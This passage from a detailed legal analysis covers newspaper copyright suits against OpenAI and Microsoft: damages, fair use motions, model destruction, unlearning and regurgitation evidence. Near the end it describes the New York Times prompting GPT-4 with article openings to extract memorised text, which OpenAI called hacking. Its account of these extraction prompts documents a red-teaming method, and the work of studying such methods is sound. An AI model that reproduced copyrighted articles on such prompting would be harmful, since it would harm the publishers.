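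Registering articles published only online used to be impractical because a publisher had to submit complete copies of its website each day, according to the Wisconsin Newspaper Association's *Copyright Office rule allows publishers to register online content* (2026). Since July 2024, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Group Registration of Updates to a News Website* (2024) has let a publisher register a month of updates for $95 by submitting an image of its home page for each day as a sample. Newspapers could already register their printed issues in groups, so an older article that also appeared in print is more likely to have a timely registration than one published only on the web.

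The Seattle Times describes its registration programme as "diligent". The newspapers list their registered works in two exhibits, but the complaint itself includes neither a total nor the registration dates.

If the newspapers registered an article too late to claim statutory damages for the first copying, they probably cannot claim them for later copying either. Courts generally treat a series of similar infringements by the same defendant as having begun with the first one. If OpenAI copied an unregistered article in 2019 and used it again in 2025, registering it in between would not normally help. The newspapers could therefore sue over the 2025 copy within the three-year time limit but still be unable to claim statutory damages for it.

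### Articles or issues

Under the same law, "all the parts of a compilation" count as one work. A newspaper issue is a compilation of articles, so a court might make one award for the whole issue, no matter how many of its articles OpenAI copied.

The closest ruling on news is a January 2023 *Report and Recommendation of the United States Magistrate Judge* from the US District Court for the Western District of Texas. Dow Jones, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal and Barron's, had sued Thomas Britton Harris, a professor who allegedly sent 6,186 of its articles to readers of a daily newsletter. Dow Jones wanted an award for each article, arguing that each had its own headline, text and photographs and that it licensed articles individually. Magistrate Judge Dustin Howell recommended one award per issue instead, because Dow Jones had registered the issues as collective works.

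Howell was even less generous about articles that Dow Jones had registered as updates to a database, recommending one award per registration, even though a single registration could cover three months of a website. If The Seattle Times or Newsday registered its website this way, hundreds of articles might qualify for only one award in total. The Copyright Office's newer method registers each update in a monthly group as a separate collective work instead of treating the group as one compilation, which suggests roughly one potential award per day.

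A Texas magistrate's recommendation does not bind a Manhattan judge, who would start with *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010). In that case, the federal appeals court in New York allowed one award per music album, not one per song. According to the law firm Proskauer, it also rejected some other appeals courts' approach of counting each item with independent economic value separately. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, takes that approach. In *VHT, Inc. v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2023), it upheld a ruling that 2,700 property photographs were separate works, although the owner had registered them as a group. The Seattle Times might therefore have had a more favorable rule on this point if it had sued in Seattle and the case had returned there for trial.

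*Bryant* still leaves the newspapers a good argument. The New York court focused on how the owners had issued their work, and they had chosen to issue albums. It distinguished earlier cases in which the owner had released songs or television episodes separately and the defendant had combined them. A newspaper's website is more like those cases, because The Seattle Times publishes each article on its own page and the Reddit links used to build WebText led to individual pages. Articles published online should therefore count separately. OpenAI's best reply is that the newspapers cannot register their work as collections and then claim damages as if they had registered each article.

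### What the rules are worth

Suppose, for illustration, that one newspaper proves infringement of 10,000 articles published in a single year, at least one in each of 365 daily issues, and that it registered them all in time.

| What counts as one work | Number | Minimum | Ordinary maximum | Wilful maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each article | 10,000 | $7.5 million | $300 million | $1.5 billion |
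| Each daily issue | 365 | About $274,000 | About $11 million | About $55 million |

Counting by issue cuts the total by a factor of 27, but the damages could still be large because the newspapers are suing over many years of work. A decade of daily issues from both papers would be about 7,300 issues, for which damages would be between $5.5 million and $219 million if the infringement was not wilful.

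The claims over copyright management information (CMI) carry separate damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. If removing CMI from each of the 10,000 articles were a violation, the total would be $25 million to $250 million. The low end is more than twice the ordinary maximum for 365 issues. The rule on compilations does not apply to CMI claims, and they do not require registration. Dow Jones conceded that it could not sue for infringement of 690 unregistered articles, but it kept its CMI claims over them.

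The third count, for removing copyright management information (CMI), could therefore be worth more than the infringement claim. But it is much less certain to succeed, because Manhattan judges disagree about whether removing CMI from a private dataset injures anyone. OpenAI could also argue that running one extraction program over one dataset was a single violation, not thousands.

### Extra damages under trademark law

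A newspaper that proves dilution of its name under federal law can ordinarily get only an injunction. If the dilution was wilful, it can also recover money, and a judge may award up to three times its actual damages. The Seattle Times also seeks up to three times its damages and the companies' profits under Washington law, which requires bad faith.

Newsday also claims triple damages under New York's dilution law, but the section it cites provides only for injunctions. Even if tripling were available, it would be of little use because the newspapers have not identified a loss.

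### The Anthropic settlement

The best-known settlement over copying text to train AI is in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action over pirated books. A federal judge in San Francisco approved the $1.5 billion settlement in July 2026, the largest recovery ever in an American copyright case. Several people have appealed the approval, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

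The settlement covers 482,460 works, according to the technology site Silicon Canals, which cited the court's order. That is about $3,100 per work before legal fees and costs, roughly four times the statutory minimum. Anthropic had reason to accept this price, because statutory damages for that many works would start at about $362 million and could reach $72 billion if a jury found the infringement wilful.

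Anthropic faced this risk because of how it had obtained the books. Judge William Alsup ruled that training a language model on them was fair use, but that building a general-purpose library from pirated copies was not, according to law professor Contreras's (2026) summary of the case law. The settlement therefore compensates for piracy more than for training. The Seattle Times and Newsday do not accuse OpenAI of using a pirate library. Their nearest equivalent allegation is that their paywalls were bypassed, for which they have little evidence so far. If Stein followed Alsup's reasoning and the newspapers could not prove unlawful access, they might receive nothing for training.

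At $3,000 a work, the hypothetical 10,000 articles would bring $30 million, and the 365 issues about $1.1 million. A news article can fetch a similar price to a book in a settlement. In 2025 a logistics company that had put 378 full Wall Street Journal articles on its website settled with Dow Jones for $1.28 million (Roush, 2025, *Dow Jones receives $1.28 million for WSJ copyright violation*). That is about $3,400 an article. But visitors to the company's website could read those articles in full, so the case is a poor match for copies in a training dataset.

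### An order to stop copying

Winning a copyright case does not automatically bring a permanent injunction. Under *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a Supreme Court patent case whose test the New York appeals court also applies to copyright, the newspapers would have to show four things:

- They have suffered an injury that cannot be undone.
- Money would not adequately compensate them.
- The hardship to them without an order outweighs the hardship to the companies with one.
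- An injunction would not harm the public interest.

The newspapers make the second point harder to prove by alleging that a well-established market for AI licences exists, because a court could then order the companies to pay the market price. Lost readers are a better argument, because it is hard to estimate with much confidence how many people would have subscribed to Newsday if they had not got used to asking ChatGPT.

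The newspapers' proposed wording, a ban on "further unlawful, unfair, and infringing conduct", is too vague for a judge to adopt, since federal rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail. A judge is much more likely to grant a narrower order. If the newspapers win on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a judge could forbid the companies from fetching pages from seattletimes.com and newsday.com without permission. The companies could comply easily, and ChatGPT could still answer questions from other sources. An order to leave the two papers out of future training datasets would also be fairly easy to follow, at least for articles that still carry their web addresses.

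### Destroying datasets and models

Section 503 gives a court discretion to impound allegedly infringing copies while a case continues. In its final judgment, the court may also order the destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies and of plates, moulds, masters and other articles that can be used to reproduce them.

A training dataset clearly falls under this law if assembling it was infringement, because it contains whole articles. OpenAI could delete the articles from The Seattle Times and Newsday and keep the rest, although it might have to wait until other publishers no longer needed the dataset as evidence.

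To have a model destroyed, the newspapers could argue that it contains copies of their articles, or that it resembles a printing plate because it can produce new copies. Both arguments depend on showing that the model retained their text. Even if the 88 words about Boeing came from the model's memory, they are weak grounds for destroying software that millions of people use for other things. On the day The Seattle Times and Newsday sued, OpenAI filed its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the older news cases, maintaining that its models very rarely repeat articles. A judge who accepted that would probably consider destruction out of proportion to the harm.

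The request to destroy the models would also fail if Stein ruled that training was fair use. If OpenAI lost only on RAG, that would not justify destroying them either, since OpenAI can stop a model from fetching pages without changing the model.

No American court appears to have ordered a developer to destroy a large language model (LLM) for copyright infringement, though few have had the opportunity. Of the three rulings on AI training in Contreras's summary, one went in Meta's favour and another, against the legal research company Ross Intelligence, was on appeal. Anthropic settled after the remaining ruling, agreeing to destroy its pirated files but keeping its models. The nearest American precedents come from consumer protection. In 2021, for example, the photo app company Everalbum agreed with the Federal Trade Commission to delete facial recognition models it had built from users'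 pictures. Those models were far smaller than ChatGPT's, and the company had consented to deleting them.

### Removing two newspapers from a model

The only sure way to remove an article's influence from a model is to train a new model from scratch without it. OpenAI could not simply delete the newspapers' articles from an existing model, because training on later texts changes the same weights.

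Retraining a model without the two newspapers' articles would take a lot of work for a small change in its training data. Suppose GPT-3's dataset had contained 100,000 of their articles, averaging 1,000 tokens each. They would have made up 100 million of the dataset's 499 billion tokens, or 0.02 percent. OpenAI would have to repeat the training on everything else to remove them.

A cheaper method, called machine unlearning, trains the existing model further so that it becomes less likely to produce particular text. The result is difficult to verify because a model that no longer repeats an article when given one prompt may still repeat it when given another. OpenAI could also leave the model unchanged and block answers that match the newspapers' articles too closely. A filter would prevent most regurgitation, but it would not satisfy a court that considered the model itself an infringing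 copy. A judge who did not want to order a model's destruction could require either method or order the companies to pay for continued use.

Destroying some of the models in the complaint would achieve little. OpenAI has already retired GPT-3. It also released the weights of GPT-2 and GPT-OSS for anyone to download, and the newspapers want only the copies that the defendants hold or control destroyed. The order would matter most for OpenAI's current models, whose training data the newspapers know least about.

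### The threat as bargaining power

A judge will probably refuse to order the destruction of models, but the request can still affect a settlement. OpenAI's lawyers can estimate the most it would owe in damages, whereas losing a current model could interrupt the company's whole business. If OpenAI saw a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing models worth $10 billion, it could rationally pay up to $10 million to remove that risk, nearly as much as the ordinary maximum in damages for 365 issues. OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares to the public and hopes for a valuation of $1 trillion, as D'Auria reported, so it has another reason to end lawsuits that could alarm investors. Folha's suit in Brazil, which also sought the destruction of models, ended in a commercial agreement.

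The Seattle Times and Newsday have less of this bargaining power than if they were suing alone. Even if OpenAI paid them, the first Alden group's similar demand would remain, so OpenAI has little reason to offer the two newspapers much extra to drop theirs.

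## September to December 2026: the companies' replies and the fair use motions

In response to the suit, Microsoft's spokesperson expressed surprise, offered to talk, and said that the company appreciated the importance of local journalism, Jaiswal reported. OpenAI did not comment on the newspapers' specific allegations. Its spokesperson said that the company uses publicly available data and that its models are "grounded in fair use", a phrase that also appears on OpenAI's public page about the New York Times case.

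A publisher still owns the copyright in an article that anyone can read free online, and "publicly available" is not a legal category. The phrase also describes Newsday's articles poorly, because the paper has a full paywall.

### Where the case stands

Searches turned up no docket sheet for the case, No. 1:26-cv-07644. The judge's name is therefore unconfirmed, as is whether the case has been transferred to the consolidated OpenAI litigation, whether it has been paused, and whether the companies have filed a formal answer. Federal rules normally give a defendant 21 days to respond after receiving a complaint, or 60 days if it waives formal delivery. Judges often extend these deadlines when a related case is close to a ruling.

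The case will probably join the others before Judge Stein and wait, as USA Today Co.'s suit did, though that suit came a month later. Neither side would gain much by arguing fair use from the beginning while the question is already before Stein.

The two newspapers' claims over OpenAI's newer models could also be paused. The best guide is Stein's decision in December 2025 to pause part of Ziff Davis's case. Stein (2025) explained in *Opinion & Order* that New York's federal courts weigh the plaintiff's interest in a quick decision against the burden on the defendant, and also consider the interests of the court, outsiders and the public. The paused claims concerned nine models that were not at issue in the other cases, so including them would have required more witnesses and documents.

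In the same order, Stein refused to pause Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had distributed articles without their copyright management information (CMI), because it needed mostly the same evidence as a claim already going ahead. Claims over GPT-5.1 or GPT-6 Astra would fail this practical test for the same reason as those over GPT-5. Stein could let The Seattle Times and Newsday proceed on the older models alone, but pausing the whole case would be simpler.

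A pause would delay a decision on the models people use now, and it could also leave the newspapers with a stronger argument about those models. When OpenAI built WebText in 2017 and 2018, publishers were not selling licences for AI training. By the time it trained GPT-5, OpenAI had been paying news publishers for about two years, so it would find it harder to argue that unlicensed copying cost publishers nothing.

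### Three months of filings in the older cases

On the day The Seattle Times and Newsday sued, OpenAI, Microsoft and five groups of news publishers each asked Stein for summary judgment, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. The publishers are The New York Times, the Daily News group, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept and Ziff Davis. The Authors Guild and other book plaintiffs filed their own motion the same day. The main contest is in these older cases because the parties have had years to collect evidence, including a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations.

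OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) covers both training and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). For the legal standard, it refers to OpenAI's longer motion against the book authors (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft likewise argued that training the model behind Copilot on books and news articles is fair use (Law360, *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*).

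Three days earlier, Stein had received the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), which supports OpenAI's position on training. A federal statute lets the department present the government's interests in any federal case without the judge's permission. The department argued that a ruling against training would slow American AI development and weaken national security. It also warned that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licences, and that the fees would mostly go to "old mainstream media companies" with large archives.

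The department speaks for the government as a whole, but its opinion does not bind Stein. The opinion conflicts in part with the U.S. Copyright Office's report on AI training, which the department told Stein he need not defer to. He does not owe the department deference either, so he should weigh both documents only on the quality of their reasoning.

On 23 October the news publishers answered OpenAI and Microsoft in a 76-page brief. They argued that neither training nor RAG is fair use and that they never gave implied permission, according to *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), a summary by PayAuthors, a website that tracks AI copyright cases. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that the publishers accused the companies of wanting to copy entire articles freely.

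On 6 November Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs, as Hendrix (2026) reported in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. The publishers' supporters include the News/Media Alliance, the investigative newsroom ProPublica, and the trade association America's Newspapers. The companies' supporters include the American Library Association, the image-generation company Midjourney, and the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation.

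Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, formally supports neither party, but in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026) he agrees with OpenAI on most of the important questions. Rijo reported that OpenAI included him among 20 filers whose support for fair use it publicised on 30 October.

Stein had not ruled on summary judgment by late November. OpenAI's list of developments in the litigation, as of 25 November, included no decision and no hearing on the motions, although OpenAI had asked for a hearing.

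### What other courts have decided

Three American cases on AI training had produced fair use rulings that the two sides now rely on.

| Case | What the developer copied | What it built | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, June 2025 | Books | General-purpose language models | Training was fair use; keeping a library of pirated books was not |
| *Kadrey v. Meta*, June 2025 | Books | General-purpose language models | Fair use, on the evidence the authors had presented |
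| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, September 2026 | Short summaries of legal points | A legal search engine | Not fair use |

*Bartz* and *Kadrey* were decided by individual trial judges in California. Both judges called training highly transformative, but neither case involved the kind of evidence the news publishers have. The authors in *Bartz* did not allege that Anthropic's chatbot gave users infringing copies, but The New York Times and others say ChatGPT repeats their articles. In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta while suggesting that authors with better evidence of market harm would often win. The *Bartz* parties later settled, and Sag's list of authorities, filed on 29 October, includes no appeal ruling on fair use in either case.

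*Ross* was the first American appeals court decision on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short statements of the legal points in a judgment. The company Ross wanted to build a competing search engine, and a contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for it. The contractor used thousands of headnotes to frame legal questions and paired each question with passages from judgments. Ross's system learned from these pairs which passages answered which questions.

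In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for a unanimous panel that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and hoped to compete directly with their owner. The panel upheld a ruling that covered 2,243 headnotes.

OpenAI can distinguish its case from *Ross* fairly easily. Ross built one product for one market and compared it to Westlaw in advertisements, and its system could not write anything new. ChatGPT can draft a letter or debug software, and most of its uses have nothing to do with newspapers.

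But it helps the publishers a good deal that Ross lost even though its search engine showed users only passages from judgments, which nobody owns, and never displayed a headnote. A central part of OpenAI's argument is that its products don't show users the copied text, and after *Ross* a developer can't be sure of winning on that ground alone.

The two sides' supporters read the ruling very differently. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, a trade group for copyright owners, takes the position in its title. Authors Alliance (2026) objects in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* that the judges should have denied protection to headnotes that closely follow the law they describe, and that they damaged fair use. The objection about headnotes applies less to a newspaper investigation,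 because a reporter has many more ways to write a story than an editor has to state a legal rule.

The *Ross* court covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, so its decision does not bind Stein. The decision could matter to Ziff Davis if the company's case returns to Delaware for trial. Any appeal by The Seattle Times and Newsday would go to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, which had not yet ruled on AI training.

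### Is training transformative?

OpenAI argues that it used the articles for a different purpose. Journalists write for human readers, while OpenAI says it wanted to extract patterns of language and facts about the world so that its models could write new text. It adds that the public never sees the training copy. It cites *Romanova v. Amilus* (2025), in which the Second Circuit discussed justifications for copying, including providing a valuable public service without giving anyone access to the copy.

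The publishers reply that the purpose is the same, because both newspapers and ChatGPT deliver news to readers. They rely on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), which concerned Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The foundation had licensed the portrait to a magazine, and magazines were also a market for Goldsmith's photograph. The Supreme Court held that because the two pictures served much the same purpose, the copier needed some justification beyond a new style or meaning.

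The publishers say OpenAI and Microsoft have none, since the companies' own experts admitted that the models did not need news articles to learn general skills. The argument is clever but could hurt the publishers later, because if the models did not need news, it is harder to claim that news made them valuable. It is also hard to reconcile with the allegation by The Seattle Times and Newsday that OpenAI deliberately favoured high-quality journalism.

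The Justice Department wants Stein to judge training separately from ChatGPT's answers. It points out that in the Google Books case the Second Circuit considered the search function, the displayed snippets and the libraries' copies one by one. It compares training to the writer Joan Didion typing out Ernest Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how the sentences worked. Nobody would make Didion pay Hemingway for everything she wrote afterwards. The comparison helps show why learning from a work is different from copying it, but Didion did not assemble millions of copyrighted works to build a commercial product.

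Sag also considers training highly transformative, but he thinks the test is what a model produces under realistic conditions. Under that test, passages that a lawyer extracts with elaborate prompts would carry little weight. The Seattle Times could argue that its Boeing example is more realistic than most, because the newspaper says the prompt contained a headline and a web address, which someone trying to get around a paywall would have.

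The Copyright Alliance argues in its amicus brief that training is not transformative, that the case would not be decided even if it were, and that *Warhol* undermines many of the older decisions OpenAI cites. The second argument is stronger than the first, because a model that writes poems and software serves a different purpose from a newspaper, even if it also answers questions about the news. Stein will probably find training transformative, as both California judges did, which would leave the market factor as the publishers' best chance.

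### Is fetching a page different from training?

OpenAI began adding retrieval to ChatGPT in early 2023 and calls the feature Browse in its motion. After a search, ChatGPT may request some of the pages it finds, and Browse takes limited excerpts from them. OpenAI says that users do not see the excerpts, that the answers include links and that the model limits how many words it uses from any one source.

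OpenAI argues that this is copying to get at facts, which earlier courts have allowed. In *Assessment Technologies v. WIREdata* (2003), for example, a federal appeals court in Chicago wrote that copying the protected material in a copyrighted database would be fair if there were no other way to extract the property data stored there.

The publishers have a stronger argument here than on training. A person who asks ChatGPT what happened at last night's Seattle City Council meeting wants what the newspaper sells, and Browse may select the newspaper's report for that reason. The Copyright Alliance cites *Fox News Network v. TVEyes* (2018), a Second Circuit case closer to the news business than *WIREdata*. TVEyes recorded television news and let paying clients search the recordings and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The court found this somewhat transformative but not fair use, because it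 made nearly all of Fox's footage available and deprived Fox of revenue.

TVEyes's clients saw the original footage, though, while ChatGPT usually rewords the facts. OpenAI can also point out that Stein has already dismissed the Center for Investigative Reporting's claim over summaries of its articles. The publishers therefore need to show either that the answers contain their wording or that the copy users don't see was itself not fair use.

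OpenAI says that in more than 96 percent of the instances of copying that the publishers attribute to Browse, it received only a short extract from Bing and never contacted the newspaper's website. If the same is true of The Seattle Times and Newsday, OpenAI copied much less of their work through Browse than they allege. Microsoft would then have to defend the copies in the Bing index, although courts have generally tolerated indexes that help people find a page.

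The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, thinks training is probably fair use but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not, Rijo reported. The Justice Department does not discuss Browse, but it notes that publishers can sell access to current and paywalled material whether or not training is fair use, which is encouraging for newspapers with full paywalls.

OpenAI argues that even if Browse is not fair use, publishers gave implied permission by leaving their websites open to ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches pages for users, after OpenAI had explained how to block it. According to OpenAI, The New York Times waited nearly a year to block it. Search engines have won with similar arguments, but in 2013 a Manhattan judge rejected one from Meltwater, a news monitoring service that had copied Associated Press stories. OpenAI replies that Meltwater offered no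 expert evidence about robots.txt, the file websites use to ask crawlers to stay away. The publishers answer that copyright owners do not have to opt out. They also say they did object, through their terms of use, by blocking crawlers and by suing.

This defence could hurt The Seattle Times, whose complaint doesn't mention that the newspaper blocked anything through robots.txt. The defence is much weaker for the period after 9 December 2025, when OpenAI stopped promising that ChatGPT-User would obey robots.txt. OpenAI cannot sensibly treat the absence of an instruction as permission if it reserves the right to ignore that instruction. It can still argue that the newspaper could have blocked ChatGPT-User's published IP addresses. Newsday's paywall keeps out everyone without a subscription, which is hard to interpret as permission to copy. For both newspapers, any implied permission ended at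 the latest when they sued.

### The kind of work and the amount copied

On the second factor, OpenAI stresses that news is published and factual. It lists some of the least creative items in the publishers' claims, including a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics and Colorado snowfall totals from October 2023. The factor should help OpenAI less with The Seattle Times's Boeing investigation, which contains far more original writing than a snowfall table. It should help more with Newsday's recurring explanation of employment statistics, which is closer to the snowfall table.

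On the amount copied, the publishers stress that OpenAI took whole articles. OpenAI and the Justice Department cite the Google Books case to argue that the amount shown to the public matters more. OpenAI says its expert found only 24 word-for-word repetitions in the 20 million conversations. The Justice Department expects neither factor to play a major role.

### Do lost licence fees count?

The fourth fair use factor is harm to the market for the articles. OpenAI argues that most of the material is too old for ChatGPT to harm its market. More than 95 percent of The New York Times's works in the case were published before OpenAI existed, and two-thirds were published before 1981. Few people would cancel a subscription because a chatbot can answer questions about decades-old news. This is a good argument about training, but it does not apply to Browse, which can retrieve articles published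 the same day.

The publishers say that OpenAI and Microsoft must prove there was no harm, because fair use is a defence. The Second Circuit took a similar view in 2024, when it ruled against the Internet Archive's free lending of scanned books even though the book publishers had produced no figures of their own for lost sales. This view helps regional newspapers, which may struggle to separate the effect of chatbots from their other troubles.

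Publishers can also claim harm without proving that they lost readers, if unpaid licence fees count as harm. The Copyright Alliance argues that they do, because companies already buy licences for AI training. It cites *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a case about scientists at the oil company Texaco who photocopied journal articles for their files. The Second Circuit counted the lost fees because publishers had set up a workable way to sell photocopying licences. The court considered only lost fees from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed", so that owners could not claim a fee for every imaginable use.

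Sag disagrees, arguing that owners cannot control the market for a transformative use, that deals made to gain access or avoid a lawsuit do not prove a wider market, and that nobody could license text on the scale of the internet. Another Second Circuit case, *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), supports the first argument. A publisher had reproduced, without a licence, small images of concert posters in a book about the Grateful Dead. The court held that the posters' owner could not claim lost fees for this transformative use, even though the publisher had paid other owners for their images.

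The two Second Circuit cases are compatible because Texaco's scientists used the articles much as any reader would, while the images in the book served a new purpose. A finding that training is transformative would therefore also weaken the publishers' claim to training fees. They would have to persuade Stein that the market for training licenses is established enough for lost fees to count anyway. The New York Times's agreement with Amazon, which covers training, is good evidence that it is.

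Licence fees are a better argument against Browse. Several publishers have sold the right to display or retrieve their current articles, and Sag's objection about scale is weaker here because a developer can leave out a website that refuses. The Seattle Times and Newsday have sold no such licence to OpenAI or Microsoft, but courts can also count fees lost in a potential market.

### Market dilution

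In *Kadrey*, Chhabria proposed market dilution as a way for authors to prove harm without showing that a model had copied their words into its answers. A language model trained on copyrighted books can quickly produce an enormous number of competing works. If readers then buy fewer books by human authors, he thought this should count against fair use. He added that authors would often win with this argument. His remarks did not decide the case because the authors had barely argued the point. The Copyright Office has endorsed a similar theory.

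The Justice Department calls Chhabria's reasoning "deeply flawed". It mainly objects that he combined two separate uses. Training copies whole works but shows the public nothing, while the answers reach the public but usually contain no protected expression. In the department's view, neither causes the kind of harm copyright is meant to prevent. For example, a new detective novel may take sales from an older one, but the older novel's author has no copyright in the genre.

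The department also objects that Chhabria adopted the theory without hearing full argument on it, and notes that he acknowledged it had never made a difference in a case before. It says that if copyright law needs to change that much, Congress should change it. It adds that the fourth factor allows a judge to consider public benefits, as the Supreme Court did in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), and that these benefits far outweigh any loss from competition.

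The EFF is among the 20 filers OpenAI quoted, and several of the filers' briefs attack market dilution, according to Rijo. Sag also doubts the theory, arguing that individual copyrights are a poor way to deal with a speculative harm to authors as a group. But he accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" could count in some circumstances, which leaves more room for market dilution than the department does.

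Chhabria's best answer is that courts must consider what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did. A student who learns from Hemingway will write a few books, but a model can produce thousands in a day. If competition on that scale made it pointless for people to write, copyright would have failed at its main purpose, even if none of the model's sentences matched theirs. The department's distinction between training and answers is clear, but developers train models to produce answers, so it seems artificial to ignore the answers completely.

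The market dilution argument is less persuasive for newspapers, though, than for novelists. A model trained on old Seattle Times articles has no information about what the city council did last night. It can write a general guide to hiking near Seattle or explain how mortgages work, which might replace some of a newspaper's less urgent features. Competition with current reporting comes mainly from Browse, and the newspapers don't need the market dilution theory to argue that.

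The Seattle Times and Newsday would also have trouble connecting the harm to their own articles. ChatGPT could write a hiking guide even if it hadn't been trained on The Seattle Times, because its training data came from so many other websites. Stein could still consider the combined effect of copying from every publisher, but the two papers would need evidence about their own markets, and their complaint includes no figures on this.

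### The claims over copyright notices

OpenAI has also asked Stein to reject the older publishers' claims that it removed CMI during training. It makes two arguments that would apply equally to The Seattle Times and Newsday. The first is that removing a notice to make a fair use cannot help anyone infringe, because fair use is not infringement. Chhabria accepted that argument in Meta's case. If Stein does too, a ruling that training is fair use would probably end the third count in the newspapers' complaint as well as much of the first.

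OpenAI also argues that it never intended to remove CMI. A web page contains thousands of lines of code, and OpenAI says its software looked for useful text to keep, not notices to delete. OpenAI relies on *McGucken v. Shutterstock* (2026), a Second Circuit decision that binds Stein. The court ruled for a picture agency that had stripped hidden data from every uploaded image, mainly to avoid viruses and protect personal information.

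The publishers respond that OpenAI's extraction programs were designed to strip CMI. They would have to prove that removing CMI was a purpose of the software, not just a predictable result. In *McGucken*, the plaintiff did not rebut the agency's innocent explanation. The publishers that sued earlier have had access to OpenAI's internal records and may be able to contradict its explanation, but The Seattle Times and Newsday rely mostly on public descriptions of the programs. After *McGucken*, their CMI claim looks weaker than it did when Stein let similar claims proceed in 2025.

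### What each ruling would do to the Seattle Times case

If Stein decides that both training and Browse are fair use, little of the newspapers' copyright case would remain. The newspapers were not parties to the motions, so they could still argue that their facts differ. Their best chance would be to prove that the companies bypassed Newsday's paywall, since Sag accepts that lawful access may matter under the fourth factor. The vicarious claim against Microsoft would shrink with the direct claim, because Microsoft cannot be vicariously liable for infringement that OpenAI did not commit.

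A claim over the Boeing passage could survive this result, because OpenAI says in its motion that a claim over a particular answer would need a separate analysis. But the passage comes from one article, so the claim could bring only one award of statutory damages.

The most likely outcome seems to be a split decision, in which the court finds training fair and either finds Browse unfair or leaves it for a jury. The precedents favour OpenAI much more clearly on training than on Browse, and the facts about Browse are more open to dispute. The newspapers would then have a useful legal rule but would still need clear examples of retrieval. The commercial value would lie mostly in current articles, which OpenAI and Microsoft already license from other publishers.

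If Stein rules that training was not fair use, The Seattle Times would benefit more than Newsday because its website appears on OpenAI's list of WebText sources. Both papers would still have to prove which registered articles OpenAI copied. The companies would almost certainly appeal, and Stein could let them appeal before any trial, as the judge in *Ross* did. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) warns that a victory for The New York Times could "wreak havoc" on AI companies' business models. Such a victory would also give OpenAI a strong reason to settle with smaller publishers during the appeal.

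Stein could also deny all the motions because important facts, most likely about market harm, remain in dispute. The older cases would then move towards jury trials, and The Seattle Times and Newsday might have to wait for the first verdict. They could learn from the evidence made public, but would need permission to use anything still under seal.

The motions could also affect the size of an award. In their October brief, the older publishers argued that statutory damages should be awarded for each article. If Stein agrees, The Seattle Times and Newsday could expect him to do the same for their online articles, rather than make one award per issue.

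## How often chatbots reproduce news, and whether publishers lose readers

OpenAI's models can repeat long passages from news articles, and the publishers in the older cases have given many examples. OpenAI and Microsoft reply that ordinary users almost never receive such passages. Both may be right, because the publishers designed prompts to draw out the text, while the companies rely on counts from millions of real conversations. The experts who made those counts looked for the older plaintiffs' articles, so their figures don't cover The Seattle Times or Newsday.

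### The hundred examples in Exhibit J

The best-known evidence of copying is Exhibit J, which The New York Times (2023) attached to its complaint. The newspaper gave GPT-4 the opening of each of 100 articles and printed the model's continuation beside the real text, with the matching words in red.

Some of the prompts were very short. One was the first 21 words of a 2020 article about Russian bounties for killing coalition troops in Afghanistan. GPT-4 reproduced about the next 150 words verbatim before omitting the word "that". A seven-word prompt was enough to start a close copy of an article about the facial recognition company Clearview AI. The first prompt in the exhibit is longer, at about 200 words.

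The copies are not always reliable. When reproducing an article about "murder hornets", GPT-4 followed the original closely for several paragraphs, then described scientists meeting in an office building instead of a man finding a dead hornet on his porch. A reader without the original could not have known where the copying stopped.

OpenAI objected to how The New York Times had obtained these results. In January 2024 it said publicly that the newspaper was "not telling the full story", Metz (2024) reported. It later alleged that the Times had made tens of thousands of attempts, using prompts such as "what's the next sentence?", and had in effect hacked its products. The Times called the hacking charge irrelevant and false, according to *NYT to OpenAI*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 OpenAI was still asking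 for the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit, and for permission to question the consultant who worked on it.

The objection is a good answer to the claim that readers use ChatGPT to get free articles. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Microsoft replies to NYT* (2024) pointed out that someone who can paste in the opening paragraphs presumably has the article already. The objection does little to answer the claim about training, because however many attempts the Times made, a model cannot produce 150 words of a particular article from a 21-word opening unless it has retained them or can look them up. But Exhibit J does not show how often this happens, because it leaves out the failed attempts and may leave out other successes.

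### How the publishers got 20 million conversations

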